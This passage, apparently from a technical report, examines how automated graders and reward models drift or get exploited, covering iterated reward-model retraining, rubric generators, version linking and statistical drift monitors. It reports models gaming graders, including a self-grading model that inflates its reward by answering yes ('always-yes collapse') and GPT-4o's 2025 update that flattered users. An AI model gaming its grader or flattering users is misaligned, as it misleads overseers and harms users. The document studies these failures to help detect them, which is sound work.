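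Human raters also make mistakes, but theirs were less likely to favor the systems tuned on metrics, because systems had not been tuned on the raters' scores. When the 2025 raters judged the same set of translations, the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Some Serbian raters marked every word of a translation as an error because it used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, yet their scores for such translations ranged from 10 to 90 points.

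The 2025 organizers published rating times for 14 language pairs, covering about 106,000 ratings and 2,100 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. Rating each system took about eight hours per language pair. A developer could manage that for one system, but comparing it with 18 others would take about 150 hours per language pair and would also require new source texts and reference translations.

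To save money, the organizers had used the automatic ranking to decide which entries people would rate. An entry with inflated scores could take a better one's place among those rated, and entries left out kept their automatic rank as the official result. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would rate every entry that year. The resulting data cover 48 systems and 102,060 rated items, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

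Organizers can also give more ratings to systems that are doing well. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) simulated this on data from earlier competitions. For the same total number of ratings, this method made fewer mistakes in ranking the best systems than an equal split did, but it provided less evidence about the weaker ones.

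## Does retraining the grader restore its validity?

The translation competition exposed inflated scores because people rated new outputs every year. A developer can also use new ratings to repair a grader. Before each round of training, the developer refits the grader to comparisons of the latest policy's answers. The grader has then been trained on the kind of answers it has to score, at least until the policy changes again. AI developers can do this much faster than the subprime lenders, who had to wait two years to learn which borrowers had defaulted.

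### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues simulated this cycle with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 million or 160 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers fitted a new reward model to those choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every configuration eight times.

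Repeating the cycle forces a developer to make three choices:

| Choice | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons to fit the reward model to | The newest 1,000; all rounds pooled; an equal sample from every round, 1,000 in total |
| Which reward model to train against | The newest; the average or the lowest of all the models' scores; a single model with their averaged parameters |
| Where the policy starts each round | The original policy; the last round's policy; a blend of the last round's policy and its starting point |

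Pooling all the comparisons worked best. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, this no longer happened with any of the three ways of choosing data, as long as each round restarted from the original policy.

Much of the advantage of pooling probably comes from having more data, since by the fourth round it used 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. When the total was held at 1,000, an equal sample from every round did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. But new answers also helped when the amount of data stayed the same. A reward model fitted to the newest 1,000 comparisons in the fourth round held up much better than one fitted to 1,000 comparisons in the first.

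Combining reward models brought little benefit at the smaller size of 160 million parameters. By the fourth round, averaging the models' scores or taking the lowest came close to the results of pooled data, but required every model to score every answer.

Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every configuration. More rounds wouldn't necessarily remove it. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy, so the conditions that would guarantee that repeated refitting converges generally don't hold.

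A better grader also didn't always correct a policy that had already overoptimized. When each round continued from the last round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Long training had made its answers less varied, which left the new grader few better answers to reward. Starting from a blend led to steady improvement on average but didn't fix the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable option, although it discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds.

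The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, and the gold model applied the same criteria in every round. Human raters are less consistent, so four rounds of human ratings might restore less of the grader's validity.

### A gap that averages hid

Over the four rounds, the average proxy and gold scores moved closer together. But two graders can agree on average and still disagree badly about a few answers, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of scores. They first rescaled each set of scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a similarity that is 1 for identical scores and falls toward 0 as they separate:

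MMD² = average similarity within the proxy scores + average similarity within the gold scores − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

The MMD is zero, apart from sampling error, if the two distributions match. Suppose that after rescaling, the proxy gives five of ten answers a score of −1 and the other five +1, while the gold model gives nine answers 0.33 and one −3. The averages and standard deviations are the same, but the MMD would be well above zero because the gold model scores one answer as terrible and the proxy gives no answer a comparably low score.

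In all four rounds, the MMD fell at first and then rose as the policy moved far from its starting point. The rise was fastest in the first round. Errors at the extremes have a disproportionate effect because training favors the answers with the highest scores.

MMD compares two sets of scores without checking which answer received which score, so a proxy that gave the right scores to the wrong answers would look perfect, like the scrambled metric in the invented table. In the last round, reward models fitted only to the newest comparisons had a consistently low MMD, yet they produced lower gold scores than models fitted to the pooled data.

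### Writing new criteria for each set of answers

Retraining can correct a grader that overrates certain answers. A different problem arises when the policy improves until all its answers meet the grader's criteria. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, addresses this problem with a grader that writes new criteria for each set of answers.

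In DynamicRubric, a generator reads the prompt and the policy's answers (eight in training) and writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A second model, which doesn't change during training, applies every criterion to every answer. An answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

In one example, two answers estimate the angular momentum of a hurricane, and one relies on an implausibly fast rotation. Before training, the generator produced criteria that checked whether each answer reasoned step by step and used the correct formula. Both did, so each scored 15 points. After training, its criteria included whether the answer calculated the rotation from the wind speed and radius, and the better answer won by 53 points to 24.

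The researchers justify the emphasis on score gaps with a short derivation. Take K answers to one prompt, and let α be each answer's share of the probability that the policy gives to those K answers. If E is the grader's score, the average score is

J = α₁E₁ + α₂E₂ + … + α_K E_K

Now shift a small amount of probability, ε, from answer j to answer i. The term for i grows by εE_i and the term for j shrinks by εE_j, so

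change in J = ε × (E_i − E_j)

Shifting probability from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one therefore raises the average score by the amount shifted times the gap between their scores. If two equally likely answers score 0.8 and 0.6, the average is 0.70. Shifting 10 percentage points of probability to the higher-scoring one raises the average by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, to 0.72. If both score 0.8, shifting probability between them gains nothing.

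This is correct for any grader, even a bad one, because J is the grader's average score, not the quality of the answers. The size of the gap between two answers' scores also matters less than the derivation suggests, and it matters most that the better answer scores higher. The researchers train with the group-relative method, which divides by the spread of the group's scores, so a gap of 0.02 can push the policy as hard as a gap of 0.2.

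### Separating answers is not the same as ranking them

The generator has two training objectives. The separation objective rewards criteria that split the current answers. If a share q of the answers meets a criterion, that criterion scores q × (1 − q), and the objective is the weighted average of these scores over all the criteria. With eight answers, a criterion that four of them meet scores 0.25, one that seven meet scores about 0.11, and one that all eight meet scores 0.

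This objective doesn't measure whether a criterion favors better answers. Suppose six of the eight answers cite a source. The criterion "cites a source" scores 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. "Cites no source" gets the same score, but a policy trained on it would learn to stop citing sources. In general, swapping every yes and no reverses the ranking of the answers but leaves the objective unchanged.

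The direction has to come from anchor data, which here means examples whose correct ranking is known independently of the grader. The researchers used a dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt. The generator writes its criteria after reading only the policy's answers, and the second model then applies those criteria to the seven anchors. Because the generator never sees the anchors, it can't write criteria that fit only them. If S is an anchor's score and the anchors are numbered from best to worst, the objective adds up, over all pairs in which i ranks above j,

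log σ(S_i − S_j) / ((j − i) × 2^(i−1))

where σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Each term is larger when the criteria put the pair in the right order. The divisor gives more weight to pairs near the top and to close neighbors. First against second counts in full, first against seventh counts one-sixth, and sixth against seventh counts 1/32.

The researchers tested graders trained with one or both objectives on six sets of answers with known preferences.

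| Training of the criteria generator | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8% |
| Anchors only | 52.7% |
| Separation only | 56.9% |
| Both | 58.1% |

Separation alone did surprisingly well for an objective that ignores quality. One likely reason is that the generator's criteria already tended to favor better answers, because it started as a general language model and was instructed to write criteria for which "yes" means the answer is good.

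The accuracy measure also favors separation, because it counts a tie as a mistake. On one of the six sets, the untrained generator picked the better of two answers only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing and suggests many ties. On another, training raised accuracy at finding the best answer from 17.8% to 51.2%, but a measure of overall ranking quality rose only from 0.894 to 0.898. Training may therefore have improved the grader mainly by breaking ties. Breaking ties helps the grader tell answers apart, but it doesn't show that anchors are nearly unnecessary. Over many rounds of training without anchors, nothing in the objective would stop the criteria from drifting toward differences that don't matter.

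### Does an updated grader train a better policy?

The researchers first trained a generator on the original policy's answers and used it to train the policy. Training the generator further on the new policy's answers made it more accurate, while training it on more answers from the original policy could make it worse. In a second round of policy training, the updated grader improved the policy's results on all four writing and conversation benchmarks, and by more than the old grader did.

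The updated grader also had more training than the old one, which could partly explain why it worked better for training the policy. But extra training on old answers didn't reliably help, so the new answers probably mattered. The comparison covers only two rounds, so it can't show whether the gains would flatten as they did in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

*EvoLM* (2026) similarly found that alternating updates between a rubric generator and a policy worked better than training the generator first and then freezing it.

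Other language models scored the policies on DynamicRubric's four benchmarks, so the gains may partly reflect preferences that the judges and the grader share. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the policy's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 38.5% to 67.1%, compared with 58.5% for a policy trained on fixed rubrics from a much larger model. A second judge, GPT-4.1, ranked the three policies in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that such checks can't replace large-scale human validation.

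Two other results depend less on a language model's grading. The trained policies scored higher than the original policy, the only baseline tested, on mathematics, science and coding questions with checkable answers. In a live test in WeChat Search, a model trained this way increased searches, time spent and positive reactions compared with the previous production model, by amounts the company kept confidential. That comparison can't isolate the effect of updating the grader. The increase in searches is also ambiguous, since people may search again because the first answer didn't help.

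### When a system grades itself

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a separate gold model supplied the labels for each new reward model. Some developers use no outside source of labels and instead have one model write the answers, grade them and learn from the grades.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere had a model grade its own answers while it trained on instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points". Another model had turned each prompt into a checklist, and the model in training judged its answers item by item. The researchers measured real performance with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. After 400 steps, accuracy had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%.

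A model that grades itself can raise its reward by writing better answers or by saying yes more often when it grades. Both changes alter the same parameters, and nothing in ordinary training favors the first. The result has been called "always-yes collapse", and it combines score inflation with saturation.

As safeguards, the researchers then trained the model as a grader on examples with known labels, and on its own recent answers when repeated votes clearly agreed. They also penalized yes votes on answers that failed the checklist as a whole.

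| Grader | Training steps | Accuracy on IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 73.9% |
| Fixed copy of the original model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Fixed, separate model (GPT-OSS-120B) | 200 | 84.0% |

Training with the fixed copy of the grader neither improved the model nor harmed it, so the collapse came from letting the grader change. The evidence for the safeguards is weaker because they were tested for only 100 steps, while the 55.1% figure comes from step 400.

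The same feedback can occur in mathematics when a model treats its own most common answer as correct. *Co-RL* (2026) reports that one such method increasingly reinforced wrong majority answers until performance collapsed late in training. When two different models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, supplied each other's labels instead, training stayed stable and accuracy on a mathematics benchmark ended about 22 percentage points higher. A second model helps less with mistakes that both models make. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which trains a policy and a rubric generator together, warns that this could amplify shared biases or lead the grader toward overly narrow criteria.

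Co-trained graders can also become worse at telling answers apart without an obvious collapse. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, followed *EvoLM* in alternating between training a policy and training its rubrics on a fixed schedule. Even with regular rubric updates, silent groups, in which every answer gets the same score, made up 27% to 32% of groups through step 800 and 44% at step 1,000. The average score on five benchmarks barely changed, from 60.8 at step 500 to 61.0 at step 1,000.

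When a rubric fails to distinguish the answers in a group, it may be missing real differences, or the answers may be nearly identical. Retraining the grader fixes only the first problem. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how much the answers in each such group varied in wording and meaning. Their system skipped groups whose answers were alike and saved two answers from each of the others to train the rubric generator. It also switched to rubric training when too many groups had uniformly high scores, instead of on a schedule. This version beat the best fixed schedule on all eight tasks tested.

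However, the system has no outside check on which answer is better. It rewards a new rubric for widening the score gap between the two saved answers in the order the old rubric ranked them. If the old rubric scored the worse answer higher, a successful update widens that answer's lead. If the two answers tied, an arbitrary rule decides which one counts as better. The good results suggest that such errors did little damage in these experiments, but the same method could reinforce a preference the policy had already learned to exploit.

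A model trained to both generate and grade outputs can deteriorate even when its reward is reliable. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) rewarded a model for code that passed unit tests. They also trained the same model to repair failed programs and, to a lesser extent, to compare programs. Between the first and sixth rounds, the pass rate on training problems rose from 59% to 70%, while accuracy on the separate HumanEval benchmark fell from 79.9% to 77.4%. After five rounds, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was about 34 times that of a model trained on the unit tests alone.

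The drop on HumanEval is about four of 164 problems in a single run, which could easily be chance. The KL difference is much too large to be chance, but the extra tasks also meant extra updates, which could have contributed to it. Repair exercises had 20 times the weight of comparisons, so the experiment is better evidence against sharing parameters between unlike tasks than against updating graders.

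These experiments support retraining a grader on new outputs when at least some of the labels come from outside the system. The case for retraining without outside labels is much weaker. It worked for a while in Chen and colleagues' system but failed badly in Dash and colleagues' experiment.

### A new grader changes the scale

Even a successful update makes the old scores hard to compare with the new ones. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) observes that training graders and policies together increases the need to keep track of versions. A grader that writes new criteria for every set of answers is an extreme case, because a score of 0.7 last month and a score of 0.7 this month may be based on entirely different criteria.

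*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured such shifts on 977 Brazilian practice essays, which human graders had scored from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. A school that changed versions between two years could have mistaken this for a large decline in its pupils' writing. A newer grader is also not necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of one model family and successive releases of another, and found a robust gain at only one step, from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters.

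Testing organizations face the same problem whenever they issue a new version of an exam. *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026) describes two common solutions. An organization can assume that the groups taking the two versions are equally able and attribute any difference in scores to the exams. Or it can reuse some questions, as American states do, to separate differences between the groups from differences between the exams. The first solution can't tell a developer whether the policy has improved, because it assumes that the policy's ability hasn't changed. But a developer can do something like the second solution by saving a set of outputs and having both the old and new graders score them.

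Suppose a policy averaged 3 under the old grader in June, and its successor averages 4 under a new grader in September. The developer rescores five saved outputs from June (in practice, a hundred or more) with the new grader.

| Saved output | Old grader | New grader | A different new grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| B | 2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| C | 3 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| D | 4 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
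| E | 5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Average | 3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The new grader scores the same outputs 0.6 points higher on average, so most of the apparent one-point improvement comes from the change of grader. September's policy beats June's by 0.4 points on the new scale. But the new grader also squeezes the scores into half the range, so 0.4 new points are worth 0.8 old ones. Linear linking corrects for both changes:

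linked score = old average + (old standard deviation / new standard deviation) × (new score − new average)

For September's policy, this gives 3 + 2 × (4 − 3.6) = 3.8. Subtracting only the average difference would give 3.4 and understate the improvement by half.

Sunkavalli tested this kind of correction by linking each version to human scores on 100 essays. The false decline of 133 points shrank to 0.1 on average, with a typical error of 6.6 points for any one set of 100 essays. Linking can remove a consistent difference in severity, but it can't make two graders agree about particular essays. Across 12 graders, the typical difference from the human score on an individual essay fell from 191 points to 160 after an average correction and to 154 after a linear one. Matching scores by percentile reduced it only to 178, because it fitted chance patterns in the sample.

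### When the link fails

The last column of the table has the same average and standard deviation as the column before it, so the formula again gives 3.8 for September's policy. But the grader in this column reverses the order of three of the ten pairs. Output A, which the old grader ranked last, gets a linked score of 3. The developer can detect such a change from the saved outputs only by comparing them one by one.

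Zhang and Yang found this when they had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, but more lenient on the strongest third, by 0.43. A straight-line conversion fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved. The same was true of Qwen, whose new version looked simply more lenient on average. Mistral's new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, so no conversion could recover the differences between them. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so anyone reading only the comments would have thought it was working.

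These changes matter most when a developer uses scores to select outputs. If a conference accepted the top 30% of proposals, switching to the new version of the grader would change 37% of the selection for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. The new versions account for 12, 35 and 14 percentage points of this turnover, respectively. The rest is noise that would appear even if the same version scored every proposal twice.

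A link can also fail if the saved outputs don't resemble the outputs whose scores it converts. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's 48 specially chosen proposals, but by 0.73 on the wider pool. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a related problem with benchmarks, where a fixed set of questions measures a model's ability poorly if the model is much better or worse than the models used to calibrate it. Developers should also keep the saved outputs out of the new grader's training data, because otherwise its scores on them may not be typical of its scores elsewhere.

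Retraining makes this mismatch likely, because a developer usually retrains the grader after the policy's outputs have changed. Suppose that by July the policy had learned to pad its answers, and the old grader gave it an inflated 4.5. The developer retrains the grader to mark padding down. June's saved outputs contain no padding, so the two graders give them the same scores and the link makes no correction. September's policy, which no longer pads, scores 4.0 and looks worse than July's, though it may be better.

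An organization can fix this by saving outputs from every version of the policy and rescoring them all with the new grader. July's outputs might then score 3.4, and the false decline would disappear. This works only if the new grader can still score the older outputs accurately, which is another reason to train it on comparisons from every round, not just the newest.

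## How can a developer tell that a grader is drifting?

Rescoring saved outputs helps a developer who already knows the grader has changed. OpenAI had no clear warning in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version did well in tests and user trials, but it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

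### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update it discusses added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

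A new signal can have this effect even if every signal scores answers as before. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the reward is a weighted average, the honest answer scores higher as long as user ratings count for less than a third of the total. Above that, training favors flattery, and a developer who checked each signal separately would find nothing wrong.

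Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation, asked experts to try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. The automated test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some experts said its behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the experts' impressions and launched the model.

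The A/B test was a weak check because its results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to please raters would do well both in training and in the test, much as a translation system that uses COMET to choose its output does well on COMET. OpenAI also said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

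OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it had seen problems with the model's behavior. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to block launches over behavior problems such as deception, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good, to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. The company published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was or how sensitive a test would have had to be to detect it.

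### How many human labels does a check need?

A developer can check for drift by regularly asking people to judge a random sample of outputs and recording how often the grader agrees with them. This gives firmer evidence than a few testers' unease, which is hard to weigh against good results. The main difficulty is collecting enough labels, because agreement in a small sample varies a lot by chance.

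Suppose agreement was 85% last quarter and has really fallen to 80%. With n labels in each quarter, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of

SE = √((0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / n) = √(0.2875 / n)

At the usual 5% significance level, the developer concludes that agreement has changed if the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold (80% power), the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

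n = 2.80² × 0.2875 / 0.05² ≈ 900

The developer therefore needs about 900 labels in each quarter. With only 300 in each, the smallest drop the developer could detect with the same power is about nine points, from 85% to 76%. If a very large earlier study has already established the 85% figure, about 430 new labels are enough.

Kong and colleagues use their weekly sample at Netflix to compare the grader with the raters instead of with its own past results. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority verdict counts as correct. The system raises an alert if the grader's score on any agreement measure is more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. If three raters match the majority 90%, 85% and 80% of the time, their average is 85% and their standard deviation is 5 points, so the alert threshold is 75%. If they match it 95%, 85% and 75% of the time, the average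 is the same but the standard deviation is 10 points, so the threshold drops to 65%.

This rule allows for weeks with difficult cases. However, three raters give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, so a grader could get 10 points worse without triggering an alert in a week when the raters happened to disagree more. The Netflix grader stayed within its limits throughout a five-week trial, so the automatic repair process has never run in live use.

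Reading the sampled outputs also revealed problems that agreement rates would not show. Some explanations met every criterion but were confusing. Others compared two stand-up comedy specials that shared descriptive tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When a problem like this recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines for both the raters and the grader. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had noticed a similar problem, but OpenAI had no test for it.

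### Measuring the grader's error

Human labels can also correct the grader's average score:

corrected average = grader's average on all outputs + average of (human score − grader score) on the labeled sample

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected average for pass-or-fail grading has no systematic error at any sample size if the labeled outputs are representative. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search results, where people label individual documents but the metric scores a whole list.

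Suppose a grader passes 90% of this month's 20,000 outputs. Raters label a random 300 and pass 78% of them, while the grader passes 89% of the same 300. Subtracting that 11-point difference from 90% gives a corrected pass rate of 79%. If the grader and the raters disagree on 15% of the sample, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 2.2 points, compared with 2.4 for the human labels alone, so a grader this inaccurate adds little information. A grader that disagreed with the raters on only 5% of the sample would reduce the standard error to about 1.3 points.

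Tracking the same difference over time can reveal drift that doesn't show up in the agreement rate. In this invented example, the raters label 300 outputs each month.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes, people fail | 9% | 13% |
| Grader fails, people pass | 6% | 2% |
| Agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Average human-minus-grader difference | −3 points | −11 points |

Agreement hasn't changed, but the grader has become 8 points more lenient relative to people. That shift is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the grader's pass rate rose from 82% to 90% over the same period, the corrected rate would be 79% in both months, and the entire rise would be score inflation. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar alarm based on a running estimate of each grader's bias on each rubric.

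The average difference can also understate disagreement, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A grader that wrongly passes 20% of outputs and wrongly fails another 20% has an average difference of zero, although it agrees with people only 60% of the time. For numerical scores, the developer should also check whether the grader and the raters rank outputs in the same order. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, reports two measures of how well its monitors score severity. It uses rank correlation for tasks such as finding the 50 worst cases, and average error for tasks where any score above a fixed threshold triggers a review.

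A single correction can also fail if the grader treats two systems differently. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests a plain-writing mode on 60 items. The grader scores the new mode 0.08 points lower, effectively a tie, but it favors long answers and the new mode makes answers shorter. The student labels 15 random items from each version without knowing which version produced them. When the student corrects each version's average separately, the plain-writing mode scores better, whereas adding the same correction to both averages would have preserved the tie.

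### Why label more of the highest scores?

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find the mistakes that training exploits, because those mistakes are concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose the grader used to agree with people on 90% of the top-scoring 5% of outputs, and now agrees on 60%. Overall agreement falls by only 1.5 points, say from 85% to 83.5%. By the earlier formula, detecting that fall in a random sample would take about 9,200 labels in each period. If the developer samples only from the top 5%, detecting the fall within that group takes about 30 labels in each period.

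To estimate the average difference for all outputs, the developer then has to weight each group by its real share of outputs. Suppose half the labels come from the top 5% of outputs, which people score 0.40 lower than the grader does on average, and half come from the rest, which people score 0.05 lower. The simple average of the differences is −0.225, but the correct figure is 0.05 × (−0.40) + 0.95 × (−0.05), or about −0.07. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an algorithm for dividing labels between types of response to make the final estimate more precise.

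Human labels on the highest-scoring outputs also show whether the correction still applies to them. A developer whose labeled outputs all score between 3 and 8 has no evidence about what a 9 means. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) therefore calculates the share of outputs that score outside the labeled range and checks whether human scores stop rising with the grader's scores near either end. If it finds both problems, it doesn't report an estimate of average quality. Some low-scoring outputs still need labels, or the developer won't find good answers that the grader underrates.

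### Checking continuously without false alarms

Frequent checks produce false alarms. A developer who runs a separate test every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Testing after every new observation makes false alarms more likely. In Li's simulations, repeating a standard test of the most recent scores this often raised a false alarm in 75% of runs without drift on one dataset and 67% on another.

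Li's alternative uses a fixed set of outputs that people have already scored. As new outputs arrive, the current grader regularly rescores one of the old ones. The monitor keeps a running total that starts at 1, and after each rescoring multiplies it by

1 + λ × (q − g)

Here g is the gap between the grader's score and the human score, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, q is the average gap when monitoring began, and λ sets how strongly the total responds. The developer uses this total to detect a harsher grader, and a second one with the sign reversed to detect a more lenient one. If the grader hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the total will ever reach 100 is at most 1%, however often the developer checks. If λ is 1 and the grader becomes harsher, so that every g is 0.1 below q, the total grows by 10% with each rescoring and passes 100 after 49 rescorings.

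Li tested the method by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave scores up to 0.07 higher on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 saved outputs and one rescoring for every five new outputs, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on the main dataset, typically after about 500 new outputs. With 50 saved outputs and one rescoring for every 20 new ones, it detected the change in only 4 runs.

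If scores on a fixed set of saved outputs shift, the grader must have changed, because the outputs haven't. This check can't detect a policy that has learned to exploit an unchanged grader, because the saved set doesn't include the policy's new outputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes comparing how the old and current graders rank a fixed set. That comparison would detect a change in order, but it has the same limitation.

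### When the outputs change and the grader doesn't

Kleinkop and colleagues studied the kind of drift that a fixed set misses. Their data were German and English e-commerce conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. Two language models, GPT-5.4-nano and a version of Gemma 4, graded streams of 500 conversation turns in which the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. At six scheduled points, the system revised the grader's prompt using the human ratings available so far. Some methods rewrote the rubric, while others chose graded examples for the prompt.

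The table shows one rubric-rewriting method with the GPT grader, on streams that began with low-scoring conversations.

| Turns | Average error | Improvement over the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the shift | 0.37 | 58% |
| 215–265, just after it | 0.66 | −12% |
| 266–417, after another revision | 0.69 | 11% |
| 418–500, after the last revision | 0.52 | 25% |

*Each figure is the median of three runs.*

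Across all the experiments, all 12 combinations of grader and method lost some of their advantage over the original prompt just after the shift. By the end, all 12 were consistently better than it again, although most hadn't regained their earlier lead.

Judging from the table, the original prompt's error fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 at the shift. The new conversations were therefore easier for the original prompt, but harder for one that the system had fitted to the earlier conversations. Kleinkop and colleagues think the rewritten rubrics may have become too specialized, though they haven't proved it. With Gemma, one method of choosing examples kept its error between 0.53 and 0.57 throughout, but other methods had much lower error before the shift.

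The researchers also tried revising the prompt whenever the average error over recent turns reached a limit. The most responsive version used the last 20 turns and a limit of 0.4. With the rubric-rewriting method, its overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. With another method, its error was 0.49, compared with 0.59. Seven of the eight error-triggered settings did at least as well as the schedule. However, the most responsive version could revise the prompt up to 25 times, compared with six on the schedule, so its advantage may come more from frequent revision than from good timing.

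The experiment also immediately supplied a human rating for every turn. A company that labels one output in a thousand would need 20,000 outputs to collect 20 ratings, and most of the harm from drift might occur in the meantime.

### A broken grader with a lower error

A grader's measured error is itself a metric, so attempts to reduce it can lower the number without improving the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automated prompt revision for contract analysis, legal compliance and code assessment. In an early prototype, one language model rated code from 1 to 5, and another rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader then produced text that the scoring program couldn't read, so the program recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell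 from 0.96 points to 0.92, so the system adopted the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

A constant score can have a low average error because most reference scores are near the middle. Suppose the correct scores for four programs are 2, 3, 3 and 4. A grader that rates them all 3 has an average error of 0.5, while one that ranks them perfectly but rates each a point too high has an average error of 1. The constant score doesn't distinguish better programs from worse ones. Checking the spread of the scores or counting unreadable responses would have revealed the problem immediately.

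Wahi later spent six rounds trying to improve a code grader on 54 software directories.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for one type of memory fault | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for another type of fault | 23 | 0.72 |
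| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewording the rubric had stopped helping, and that making the grader give its reasons before its score worked better. The evidence is thin, since Wahi ran each version once and the last version matched the reference scores on only three more directories than the original. People had scored only 15 of the directories, and the reference scores for the other 39 came from a language model that Wahi had tuned to within 0.3 points of the human scores on average. Part of the gain may therefore be closer agreement with another model, which could share the grader's errors.

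Testing a grader on the cases used to tune it can overstate its accuracy. In an earlier result, one prompt matched the reference scores on 80% of the 15 directories used to tune it, but on only 52% of the full set of 54.

### Held-out cases and canaries

To detect this kind of overfitting, Wahi sets some cases aside at the start and never shows them to the models that revise the prompt. Those models also don't learn why a held-out case failed, because the coordinating program extracts only the overall pass rate. If the pass rate rises on the visible cases but not on the held-out ones, the revisions have probably overfit the visible cases.

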